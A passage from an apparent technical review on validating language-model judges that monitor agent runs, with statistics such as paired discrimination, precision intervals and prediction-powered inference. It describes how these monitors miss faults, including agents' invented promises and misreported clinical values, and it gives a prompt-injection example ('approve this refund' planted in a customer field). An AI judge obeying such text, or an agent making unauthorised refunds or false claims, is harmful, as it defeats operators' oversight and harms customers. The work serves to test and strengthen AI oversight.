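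The environment may also have changed since the run. If a colleague notices the forbidden cancellation and restores the booking, a judge that opens the database the next day will find the booking in place and may pass the run. The operator can avoid this by saving a snapshot when the run ends. Replaying the actions, as AJ-Bench does, works only if they lead to the same state every time. Shi and colleagues excluded office tasks with unstable screens and search tasks about fast-changing facts such as prices, so their results provide little evidence about judges in less predictable settings.

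A judge that can act may also cause damage. Submitting a booking form to test it, for example, may create a real booking. You et al. also warn of prompt injection, where text on a web page or in a file contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from its operator. They recommend strict limits on what a judge's tools may do. An airline could prevent accidental changes by giving the judge read-only access to a snapshot, but a customer could still write "approve this refund" in a field that the judge reads.

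## Testing a judge with matched faulty and correct runs

A judge may have all the evidence it needs and still not use it. A direct test is to give the judge two runs that differ by a single fault and check whether its verdict changes. If it flags both runs, or neither, it hasn't detected the fault.

### Building a matched pair

Suppose an airline customer asks to cancel a ticket they bought that morning. The agent looks up the booking, sees the purchase date, cancels the booking and tells the customer. A researcher can turn this into a matched pair as follows:

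1. Confirm that the original run is correct, since any mistake in it would end up in both versions.
2. Make one edit that breaks a known rule. Here, delete the call that looks up the booking.
3. Replay the edited calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so that every tool result comes from the software and not from the researcher. The airline's software doesn't check eligibility, so the cancellation still goes through.
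4. Give the judge each version separately, with the same prompt.
5. Repeat this for many runs, then subtract the judge's flag rate on the correct versions from its flag rate on the faulty ones.

The result is the judge's paired discrimination. If the judge flags only the faulty version in $b_{10}$ of $n$ pairs, and only the correct version in $b_{01}$, then

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{its correct version})$$

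A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random averages 0. The faulty and correct versions of a run involve the same customer and request, so if the judge distrusts a certain kind of request, that distrust raises both flag rates equally and cancels out. Subtracting a false-alarm rate measured on unrelated correct runs wouldn't correct for this.

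### A support desk with six kinds of fault

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used this design on a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy and check eligibility. The agent must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply to the customer. The software will pay a refund even if the agent skipped the eligibility check.

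The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. The correct runs come from a script that follows the procedure. For 251 of the faulty runs, the set also includes the correct version. Two judges used Qwen2.5 14B. One read only the request and the final reply, while the other read the whole run and was told to check each step.

| Inserted fault | Reply-only judge: detection rate | Δ | Step-checking judge: detection rate | Δ |
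|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

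The first four faults don't change the reply, so the reply-only judge can't detect them. Its detection rates of 34% to 76% on these faults only reflect how often it flags the correct versions. From these rates alone, a reader might wrongly conclude that the judge catches three quarters of wrong refunds.

The detection rates differ between the four faults because the judge tended to flag replies that announced a refund. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, but 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. The two refund faults can occur only where a refund is due, so they have the highest rates. Two months later, Mohammadi reran the judge on a newer version of the software that runs the model. The detection rates on these four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

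Even with the faults separated by their consequences, unpaired results make the reply-only judge look better than it is at catching the faults that matter most. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, but only 45% of the others. After pairing, these figures fall to 0.39 and 0.05, and the 0.39 comes entirely from runs that stopped early.

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults of the first four kinds and none of the 100 correct runs, although its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The test was fairly easy because the prompt describes each kind of fault, and some of its examples match the inserted faults almost exactly, including one about looking up the order a second time instead of the refund policy. The correct runs also all follow the same six-step script, which makes any departure from it easy to spot.

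Even so, the judge missed most of the invented promises, which the prompt also describes. Mohammadi used four different sentences for these promises. The judge flagged all 8 runs in which the reply promised a voucher as an apology, but only 1 of the 42 runs with one of the other three sentences. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentions. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might help, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

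With the same step-checking prompt, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 correct ones. It named the exact faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it would look fairly good on a localisation benchmark made up only of failed runs.

### Separating the input from the instructions

The two 14B judges differed in their input and their instructions, so either difference could explain the gap. Mohammadi published predictions, then tested all four combinations of input and instructions.

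| Judge reads | Judge's task | False-alarm rate | Δ, first four faults | Δ, early stops | Δ, invented promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Whole run | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Whole run | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The judge needs to see the steps to detect any of the first four faults, but its instructions also matter. When it saw the whole run but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged all 100 refund faults, compared with only 32 of the 50 lookups of an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. It apparently flagged faults that involved money without being told to look for them, but mostly did not flag a wasted lookup.

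None of the combinations worked well on invented promises, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The test covered only one model on one task, so a stronger model or a better prompt might do better.

### Matched runs with medical records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, repeated the design with agents that look up laboratory results and place orders in a simulated health-record system. The study started from 193 correct runs, of which 137 came from language-model agents and the rest from scripts. These produced 416 faulty versions, with faults such as a tenfold change in dose, an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. The table averages six open-weight judges, all with instructions to check each step:

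| Judge reads | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When given only the task and the answer, the judges couldn't detect even the faults that changed the answer, presumably because they had nothing to compare the answer with. The record system's responses helped most. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it reduced paired discrimination by 0.18 when the agent had misreported a clinical value. The reasoning sometimes contains the same false value, so it may have made the error more convincing.

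Misreported values were the hardest faults to detect, with a paired discrimination of 0.45 when the judges had the whole run. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a run. In nine, the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. Like the judge that accepted invented promises, these judges sometimes noticed the problem but didn't fail the run for it.

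Matching is also useful when the overall false-alarm rate is low. The judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but their paired discrimination on these runs was at most 0.74. They must therefore have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions of these runs, although their false-alarm rate over all correct runs was only 6%.

A rule-based program caught all 38 skipped checks and none of the 60 wrong clinical codes, while the judges caught 95% of both. A majority vote of the judges had a detection rate of 87%, which rose to 97% when runs flagged by the program were also counted. However, Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs, so it couldn't raise false alarms in this test.

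### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

A judge might also change its verdict after any edit, even one that creates no fault. To check for this, Ghafouri included 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a request, and found that they had little effect.

Chen and colleagues give a general form of this test. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on item $x$, and $Tx$ the item after edit $T$. They define two probabilities:

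$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \quad \text{for edits that preserve the property}$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \quad \text{for edits that alter it}$$

$S$ measures invariance and $R$ measures sensitivity. A judge that returns the same verdict for every input has $J(x) = J(Tx)$ for every edit of either kind, so $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. The average of $S$ and $R$ is 0.5 for both judges, which is why Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

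They also prove that neither number limits the other. For any values $s$ and $r$, a judge could keep its verdict with probability $s$ after a harmless edit and change it with probability $r$ after a meaningful one. Evidence that a judge ignores length, formatting and word order therefore can't show that it notices faults.

Sensitivity is closely related to paired discrimination. When each edit inserts a fault, $R = (b_{10} + b_{01})/n$, so $R$ also counts pairs in which the judge flags only the correct version. A judge that flips a coin has an $R$ of about 0.5 but a $\Delta$ of about 0. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 3 of Mohammadi's 251 pairs, each time flagging only the correct version, so its $R$ was 0.012 and its $\Delta$ was −0.012.

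Chen and colleagues measured $S$ and $R$ on scientific claims, not agent runs. Seven judges assessed whether a sentence claimed more than its evidence supports. For example, an edit might widen a claim about one river basin to all basins, or change "may improve" to "improves". Three people checked the edits, and an edit counted only if most of them thought it had the intended effect. The judges graded each sentence on a scale, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off to keep $S$ above 0.90.

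On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the meaningful changes. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.561. Judges noticed changes that made a claim wider (0.383) more often than changes that made it more confident (0.262).

These figures don't measure how often a judge would miss a forbidden cancellation. Deleting "may" is a much subtler change than skipping a required check, and a judge could lower its grade without crossing the cut-off. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models.

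The study also shows that harmless edits are hard to write. The model that padded sentences with filler used phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. The annotators judged that 67% of 46 padded sentences no longer made the same claim as the original. After the researchers added an automatic filter for such phrases, the share fell to 11%. Similar mistakes are easy to make with agent runs. For example, swapping two lookups is harmless under many policies but violates one that prescribes their order.

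### Do inserted faults resemble real ones?

The main objection to this method is that agents may not make the kinds of mistakes that researchers insert. Software engineers have faced the same objection to mutation testing for decades. In mutation testing, they make small changes to a program, called mutants, and count how many the program's tests catch.

Their usual reply relies on the coupling effect, which *Mutation Analysis* (2022) defines as the claim that tests able to detect simple faults will probably detect complex ones too. If so, mutants don't need to look like real faults. The evidence for this is fairly good but not unanimous. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites research in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of whether tests would find real faults, and one study that doubted this. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated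 Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as a substitute for real faults in many settings but warns that they may over-represent simple arithmetic and logic errors.

This evidence may not carry over to judges. A software test runs the program and checks what it does, but a judge reads a text and might respond to traces of the editing. Even for deep-learning software, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) treats the realism of mutants as an open question.

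Xu and Gao found such traces in tests of step localisation. In one set of 311 runs by a text-game agent, the procedure that inserted the fault also left the agent's reasoning blank in every later step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the fault in 99.7% of these runs. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when reasoning was added to the blank steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not fine-tuned on the runs, lost at most 9 points.

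Traces of editing therefore seem most dangerous for judges trained on inserted faults, such as the fine-tuned model in CompliBench. But prompted judges can also perform differently on inserted and natural faults. On another benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro located 63.9% of inserted faults and GPT-4.1 located 48.1%, but both located 54.5% of natural ones. The loss of DeepSeek's lead suggests that performance on the two kinds of fault isn't closely linked, but with only 55 natural faults, it could be chance. The type of task may also explain part of the difference, because all the coding failures were inserted, while most natural failures came from other tasks.

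Researchers can also insert the fault into a tool result instead of the agent's actions, but a judge may then blame an agent that handled the fault correctly. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. An agent that reads the reservation again and notices the problem has done nothing wrong. When asked whether the agent had relied on the false information, one judge answered "yes" for 16 of 20 runs with an inserted fault in which the agent hadn't, compared with 5 of 32 runs without an inserted fault. The judge was apparently reacting to the fault in the record rather than to a mistake by the agent. To detect this, a test needs a third version of each run, in which the tool result is false but the agent handles it correctly.

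The most direct evidence on realism comes from 60 support-desk runs in which Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent. A rule-based program found faults in 13 of them, all early stops. The same model then judged the runs:

| Judge | Inserted early stops flagged | Agent's early stops flagged | Agent's other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only, judges the reply | not reported separately | 11 of 13 | 18 of 47 |
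| Whole run, checks each step | 44 of 50 | 6 of 13 | 4 of 47 |

The step-checking judge was much worse at detecting the agent's own early stops than the inserted ones. An inserted early stop ends with a message that the agent is still looking into the request, which makes the fault obvious. In all seven cases the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the request.

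The step-checking judge also lost its advantage over the reply-only judge. It flagged the agent's faulty runs at a rate 38 percentage points higher than the other runs, compared with 46 points for the reply-only judge. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to show that the reply-only judge is better. The runs also aren't matched pairs, and the program can't detect invented promises or unnecessary lookups. The step-checking judge flagged four of the other runs, and all four contain a repeated call, so some of these flags may be correct.

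The mix of faults also matters. Mohammadi inserted each kind equally often, but the program found only one kind in the agent's runs. An operator can partly correct this by measuring paired discrimination separately for each kind of fault and weighting the results by how often agents make it. In 1,260 unedited runs by Ghafouri's agents, the most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and claims to have submitted orders that the agent never sent. Judges were worse at several of these than at wrong doses or codes, so an equal mix probably overstates how well they would do in practice. Reweighting doesn't help when the inserted examples of a fault are easier than the real ones, as the early stops were.

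Matched runs are therefore more useful for ruling a judge out than for approving one. A judge that misses an invented promise in a six-step run is unlikely to catch one in a long conversation, but a judge that catches an obvious early stop may still miss a subtle one. Researchers could test whether inserted faults also help in choosing between judges by scoring a dozen judges on both inserted and natural faults and checking whether the rankings agree. Mohammadi compared only two judges on real agent runs, and Ghafouri reports no judge verdicts on unedited faulty runs.

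## From error rates to a decision to trust

A judge that has done well on matched and hand-labelled runs has a measured detection rate and false-alarm rate, each based on a limited number of cases. To decide what to do when the judge flags or passes a run, an operator also needs to know how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What an alarm means when faults are rare

Precision is the share of flagged runs that are really faulty. If $\pi$ is the share of all runs that are faulty, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

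$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged 85.7% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 runs in live use are faulty, a far smaller share than in the test. The judge would catch about 43 of them, and if it never raised a false alarm, its precision would be 100%.

But 100 correct runs are too few to establish that. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still raise no false alarms on 100 correct runs about 2.5% of the time, so 3.6% is the upper end of the 95% interval. At that rate the judge would flag 34.4 of the 950 correct runs, and its precision would be 42.9 / (42.9 + 34.4), or 55%. Given this test result, an operator might be able to act on every alarm or might find nothing wrong in almost half of them. The reply-only judge, which flagged 33% of correct runs, would have a precision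 of 9%.

Precision also changes when the judge is used on a different kind of work. A judge that catches 80% of forbidden writes and flags 5% of correct runs would have 79% precision in Im's airline conversations, where the rate of forbidden writes is 19.3%, and 11% in the retail ones, where the rate is 0.8%.

### How much a perfect score proves

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes in Im's labelled sample. If its true detection rate is $D$, the chance of this result is $D^{11}$. The 95% exact interval includes every rate for which this chance is at least 2.5%, so its lower end is $0.025^{1/11}$, or about 72%. The result is therefore consistent with a judge that misses more than a quarter of forbidden writes.

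| Faulty runs, all caught | Lower end of the 95% interval for detection |
|---|---|
| 11 | 72% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 368 | 99% |

If the operator only wants an upper limit on the miss rate, a one-sided 95% limit is enough. That limit is 1% if the judge misses none of about 300 faulty runs. Finding 300 faulty runs by random sampling would require labelling about 6,000 runs at a fault rate of 5%, or 37,500 at the retail rate. This amount of labelling is the main practical argument for planted faults and enriched samples, despite their weaknesses.

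These calculations assume independent cases, but repeated runs of one task, such as Im's 24 runs per task, are not independent. They involve the same customer, booking and policy clause, so a judge that misreads the clause will probably be wrong in many of them.

The repetition makes the agreement estimate much less precise. If all 2,160 runs were independent, the 56.2% agreement between Im's main judge and the end-state check would have a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. Im's interval, which allows for the repetition, runs from 49.6% to 62.7%, a margin of 6.6 points. Roughly a tenth as many independent runs, about 220, would give a margin that wide.

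Im calculated the interval by resampling tasks instead of runs:

1. Draw 50 airline tasks from the original 50 and 40 retail tasks from the original 40, allowing repeats. Some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include every run of each drawn task and recalculate the agreement.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

This procedure, a bootstrap, fails when the judge's score is perfect. Every resample of 11 catches out of 11 gives 100%, which would suggest no uncertainty. A cautious alternative is to count tasks instead of runs. If the 11 forbidden writes came from five tasks, the lower end of the exact interval would be $0.025^{1/5}$, or 48%.

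Bootstraps are also unreliable for small samples in general. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. An interval based on 50 airline tasks may therefore still be somewhat too narrow.

### Correcting the share of flagged runs

Sometimes an operator wants to know how many runs are faulty, not which ones. The share that the judge flags is a poor answer because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. If $q$ is the flagged share, then $q = \pi D + (1-\pi)F$. Solving for the true share of faulty runs gives

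$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{D - F}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for language-model judges. If a judge flags 10% of all runs, and it catches 40% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, the true share of faulty runs is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 21%, more than twice the share it flagged.

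The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. Suppose an airline has 1,000 runs, and people label 200 of them at random. They find 42 faulty runs, of which the judge flagged 17, and 158 correct runs, of which it flagged 3. It also flags 10% of the 800 unlabelled runs. That 10% has a margin of error of 2.1 points. Dividing by $D - F$ increases the margin to 5.4 points even if both error rates are known exactly. They are not, since one of them rests on 42 runs and the other on 158. With $n$ unlabelled runs, $m_f$ labelled faulty runs and $m_c$ labelled correct runs, the approximate variance is

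$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{(D-F)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \pi^2\,\frac{D(1-D)}{m_f} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_c}\right]$$

For the airline, this gives a margin of 10.6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 32%.

The correction divides by $D - F$, so the size of this gap largely determines whether the correction is usable. Here the gap is 0.38, which multiplies any error in the flagged share by 2.6. A gap of 0.1 would multiply it by ten. If a judge flags faulty and correct runs equally often, the gap is zero and no correction is possible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the gap with its interval before anyone relies on a corrected estimate.

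When runs are clustered, the interval has to reflect both the clustering and the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To correct the similarity rate over 65,704 pairs, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for both error rates each time, and applied the correction formula to each draw.

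### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

The airline could also ignore the judge and use only the human labels. People found 42 faulty runs in a random sample of 200, which is 21% with a margin of error of 5.6 points, about half the margin of the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to improve on human labels alone. If it is equally accurate on faulty and correct runs and can read an unlimited number of them, it must be right about 85% of the time when half the runs are faulty, and about 96% of the time when 5% are. On votes between chat answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough.

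Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the judge's flagged share and uses the labelled runs to measure how far off that share is. In the labelled runs, the judge missed 25 faults and raised 3 false alarms, so it flagged 22 runs too few, or 11% of 200. Adding this to the 10% flagged among the other runs gives 21%. Another way to write the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\hat q_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat q_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

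where $\bar y$ is the share that people marked as faulty, $\hat q$ is the share that the judge flagged, and $\lambda$ is 1. A tuned version chooses $\lambda$ from the data, so that a poor judge gets little weight. In the airline example, the best value is about 0.57.

| Estimate of the faulty share | Result | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 10% | ±2.1 |
| Corrected with the two error rates | 21% | ±10.6 |
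| 200 human labels alone | 21% | ±5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 21% | ±5.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 21% | ±5.0 |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with enough data, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction.

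How much the judge adds depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo uses a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{labelled}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{labelled}}/N\right)}$$

The airline's judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.27, so combining it with the 200 labels gives an estimate about as precise as 255 labels alone would. A judge that caught 90% of faults with the same false-alarm rate would raise that to about 540. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2.

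Prediction-powered inference requires people to label a random sample of the runs in question. If the airline only has last month's labels and the share of faulty runs has changed since, the estimate will be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on error rates still works if the judge's error rates have stayed the same. It also works with a validation set in which half the runs are faulty. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a design between random and fixed samples, in which people review more of the kinds of case where the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

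Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition being compared. That may be enough for average quality scores, but if 5% of runs are faulty, 30 random runs would include only one or two faulty ones, far too few to decide whether to trust a judge.

A judge with high agreement still needs the correction. When Arawjo simulated biased judges, one with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false difference in about 37% of tests. In another constructed example, scores from a judge that favoured long answers showed no difference between two versions of a writing assistant. After correction with 15 human labels for each version, the version with shorter answers was ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

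### Scores that a judge has to beat

Judges don't always do better than a method that passes everything without reading it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find defective items in BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences. The human majority judged about 5.5% of the pairs defective, so accepting every pair would match the majority on about 94.5%. The models matched it on 94% to 95% but found only 9% to 20% of the defective pairs. A single human judge matched it on 87% but found 47% of the defective pairs.

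Another baseline uses only structural features of a run, such as its length. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested this on 660 tau-bench runs, only 64 of which had succeeded. Ranking runs by their number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.72, because failing agents tended to take more steps. Transcript length gave 0.64, while a judge based on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.43 and called 99% of the runs failures. The study tested one fairly small judge with one prompt, so it is weak evidence about stronger judges. But an AUROC of 0.7 on this data could come from counting steps.

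Such shortcuts work better in some domains than in others. Transcript length alone scored 0.74 on the airline runs and 0.46 on the retail runs. Evaluators therefore have to calculate a baseline for each domain separately, on the same runs they use to test the judge.

An even simpler baseline for step localisation is to always name the last step, which was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three of Naagarajan and Streif's datasets. Most of the agents had given up, and the labelling rules placed the fault at the step where they gave up. A GPT-4o judge was less accurate than this baseline on all three datasets. On one of the datasets, telling the Mistral judge about the labelling rule raised its accuracy from 41% to 85%, so much of its apparent weakness came from using a different definition of the decisive step.

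Rules written for the task are usually the strongest alternative to a language-model judge, but they need testing on real runs too. Mohammadi wrote a rule that checks whether the agent made the required calls in order. It caught all 50 cases in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of the refund policy, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. But on runs by a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the main checker had passed.

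The comparison between a judge and a rule also needs an interval. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy and Im's one-bit rule don't differ significantly, but the interval for correct handling runs from 14 points worse for Sol to 8 points better, so the two may well differ by an amount that matters to an operator.

### Reliability statistics that don't describe the judge

Some teams borrow reliability statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Several can be computed without knowing the correct answers, which makes them attractive when labels are expensive. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tests three of them on 180 short science answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded against ten-item checklists. The correct verdict on every item was known from how the answers were built.

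The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the checklist items rank the answers consistently. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A reader might take 0.52 as a sign of a mediocre judge, but a judge that never made a mistake would have scored the same. The value comes mostly from the answers, as a closely related formula shows. If $K$ is the number of items and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between them, then

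$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10 \times 0.098}{1 + 9 \times 0.098} \approx 0.52$$

The items were only weakly correlated because each answer contained a random selection of them. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, concern pass-or-fail decisions and are easy to mistake for the judge's accuracy. The judge's decisions were right for 90% to 96% of the answers, depending on the pass mark, but the dependability index was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even for verdicts with no errors, it was 0.54 to 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of checklist items, was 0.75 to 0.85 for the error-free verdicts.

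These statistics are useful for designing a checklist. To learn about the judge, a team needs correct labels or at least has to vary the judge's prompt. A team with labels can usefully calculate any reliability statistic on the labels themselves, which gives the value a perfect judge would get. If the actual judge gets about the same value, the team can learn little about that judge from the statistic.

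### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a human review costs $5 and an uncaught forbidden write costs the airline $200. A review is then worth paying for whenever the probability of a fault is above 2.5% ($5/$200). An alarm with a precision of 11% is well above this threshold, even though eight out of nine such alarms are false.

The same costs can be used to compare judges. The table applies GPT-5.6 Sol's rates from Im's labelled sample to 1,000 runs. Without the policy, Sol's detection rate was 45% and its false-alarm rate was 20%. With the policy, the rates were 100% and 73%. The calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise a fault and can undo it.

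| | Cost if 5% of runs are faulty | Cost if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Sol without the policy | $6,520 | $2,100 |
| Sol with the policy | $3,700 | $3,650 |
| Review everything | $5,000 | $5,000 |

At a fault rate of 5%, the judge that wrongly fails most correct runs is the cheapest option. At 1%, the airline would do slightly better with no judge. But these numbers rest on only 11 cases. If the true detection rate with the policy is 72%, the low end of its interval, the cost at a 5% fault rate rises to about $6,480, and reviewing everything becomes cheaper. The airline therefore can't decide from Im's sample whether to use the judge.

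A judge that gives a graded score also needs a threshold, and the 2.5% can't be applied to the score directly because a judge's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. Someone has to check what share of runs with a given score are faulty, and that share depends on how common faults are overall. If half of validation runs but only 5% of live runs are faulty, a score that means a 2.5% chance of a fault in live use means a 33% chance in the validation set.

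The team should choose the threshold using different runs from those in the final test. If it tries 20 thresholds and reports the best result on the same data, part of that result is luck. The same applies to prompt changes, including informal ones made after reading a few of the judge's mistakes.

Naagarajan and Streif set their detector's threshold without needing any faulty runs. The detector measures how far an agent's internal activations are from those in known successful runs, and the threshold is the score that 10% of the successful runs exceed. At that setting, precision was 25% with a fault rate of 5%, and 6% with a fault rate of 1%. They recommend using the scores to rank runs for human review, which also suits an operator who can review only a fixed number of runs per day.

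A judge that checks calls before they run can allow a call, block it or refer it to a person. If wrongly blocking a customer who was entitled to cancel costs $50 and a referral costs $5, blocking without review is cheaper than referral only when the call has less than a 10% chance of being correct. The judge should allow calls with a fault probability under 2.5%, block those above 90%, and refer the rest.

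Referring uncertain runs to people doesn't catch mistakes that the judge makes confidently. Mohammadi had a judge read each run three times and took the majority vote. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three readings flagged the run. Flagging a run whenever at least one reading flagged it raised detection of these promises to 36%, but overall precision at a 5% fault rate fell from 82% to 70%. People therefore also need to review a random sample of the runs that the judge confidently passed.

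### A validation plan for the airline

The following plan uses the costs above and made-up test results.

1. Define the fault and the use. The judge will read every finished run in which the agent changed a booking and decide whether a person should review it. The fault is a forbidden write. The airline rewrites any clause that two careful readers interpret differently, such as the one about upgraded basic economy tickets.

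2. Set the rule for accepting the judge before testing it. The airline will use the judge only if it costs less than both passing and reviewing everything, even when the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both at the bad ends of their intervals. This is deliberately strict, since both are unlikely to be that bad at once.

3. Write the baseline. Ordinary code can flag any cancellation of an economy booking that is more than 24 hours old and uninsured, on a flight that the airline has not cancelled. It can't decide whether insurance covers the customer's reason, so the judge has most to add there.

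4. Develop the judge on one set of runs. This set contains matched pairs and some hand-labelled runs, and the team uses it to choose the model, the prompt and the threshold. A judge that can't tell the faulty version of a pair from the correct one goes no further.

5. Label a separate test set. Two people independently label 600 random runs, each from a different customer, without seeing any verdicts. At 20 minutes per run, this takes each of them 200 hours. They find 30 forbidden writes, a rate of 5% with an interval from 3.4% to 7.1%.

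6. Run the judge on the test set once. It catches 28 of the 30 forbidden writes, or 93%, with an interval from 78% to 99%. It flags 17 of the 570 correct runs, or 3%, with an interval from 1.7% to 4.7%.

7. Calculate the cost. For 1,000 runs, the measured rates imply 75 reviews and about three missed faults, which cost about $1,040. At the bad ends of both intervals, the cost is about $2,630. Even if 7.1% of runs are faulty, it is about $3,630, still below the $5,000 for reviewing everything. The judge meets the rule.

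8. Compare it with the baseline. The code catches 24 of the 30 forbidden writes, including the two that the judge missed, and flags 6 correct runs. The judge alone caught six faults and the code alone caught two, a difference that could easily be chance (an exact test gives p = 0.29). If the plan said in advance that the airline would also test the two together, it can now use both, since between them they caught all 30 with at most 23 false alarms.

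A test with only 30 faulty runs is enough here because the costs of the options differ so much. It would also have been enough to reject a weak judge. If the judge had caught 20 of the 30, the low end of its interval would have been 47%. The cost at that rate would have been about $5,620, so the airline would have kept reviewing every run.

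## Whether a validated judge stays valid for new agents, domains and uses

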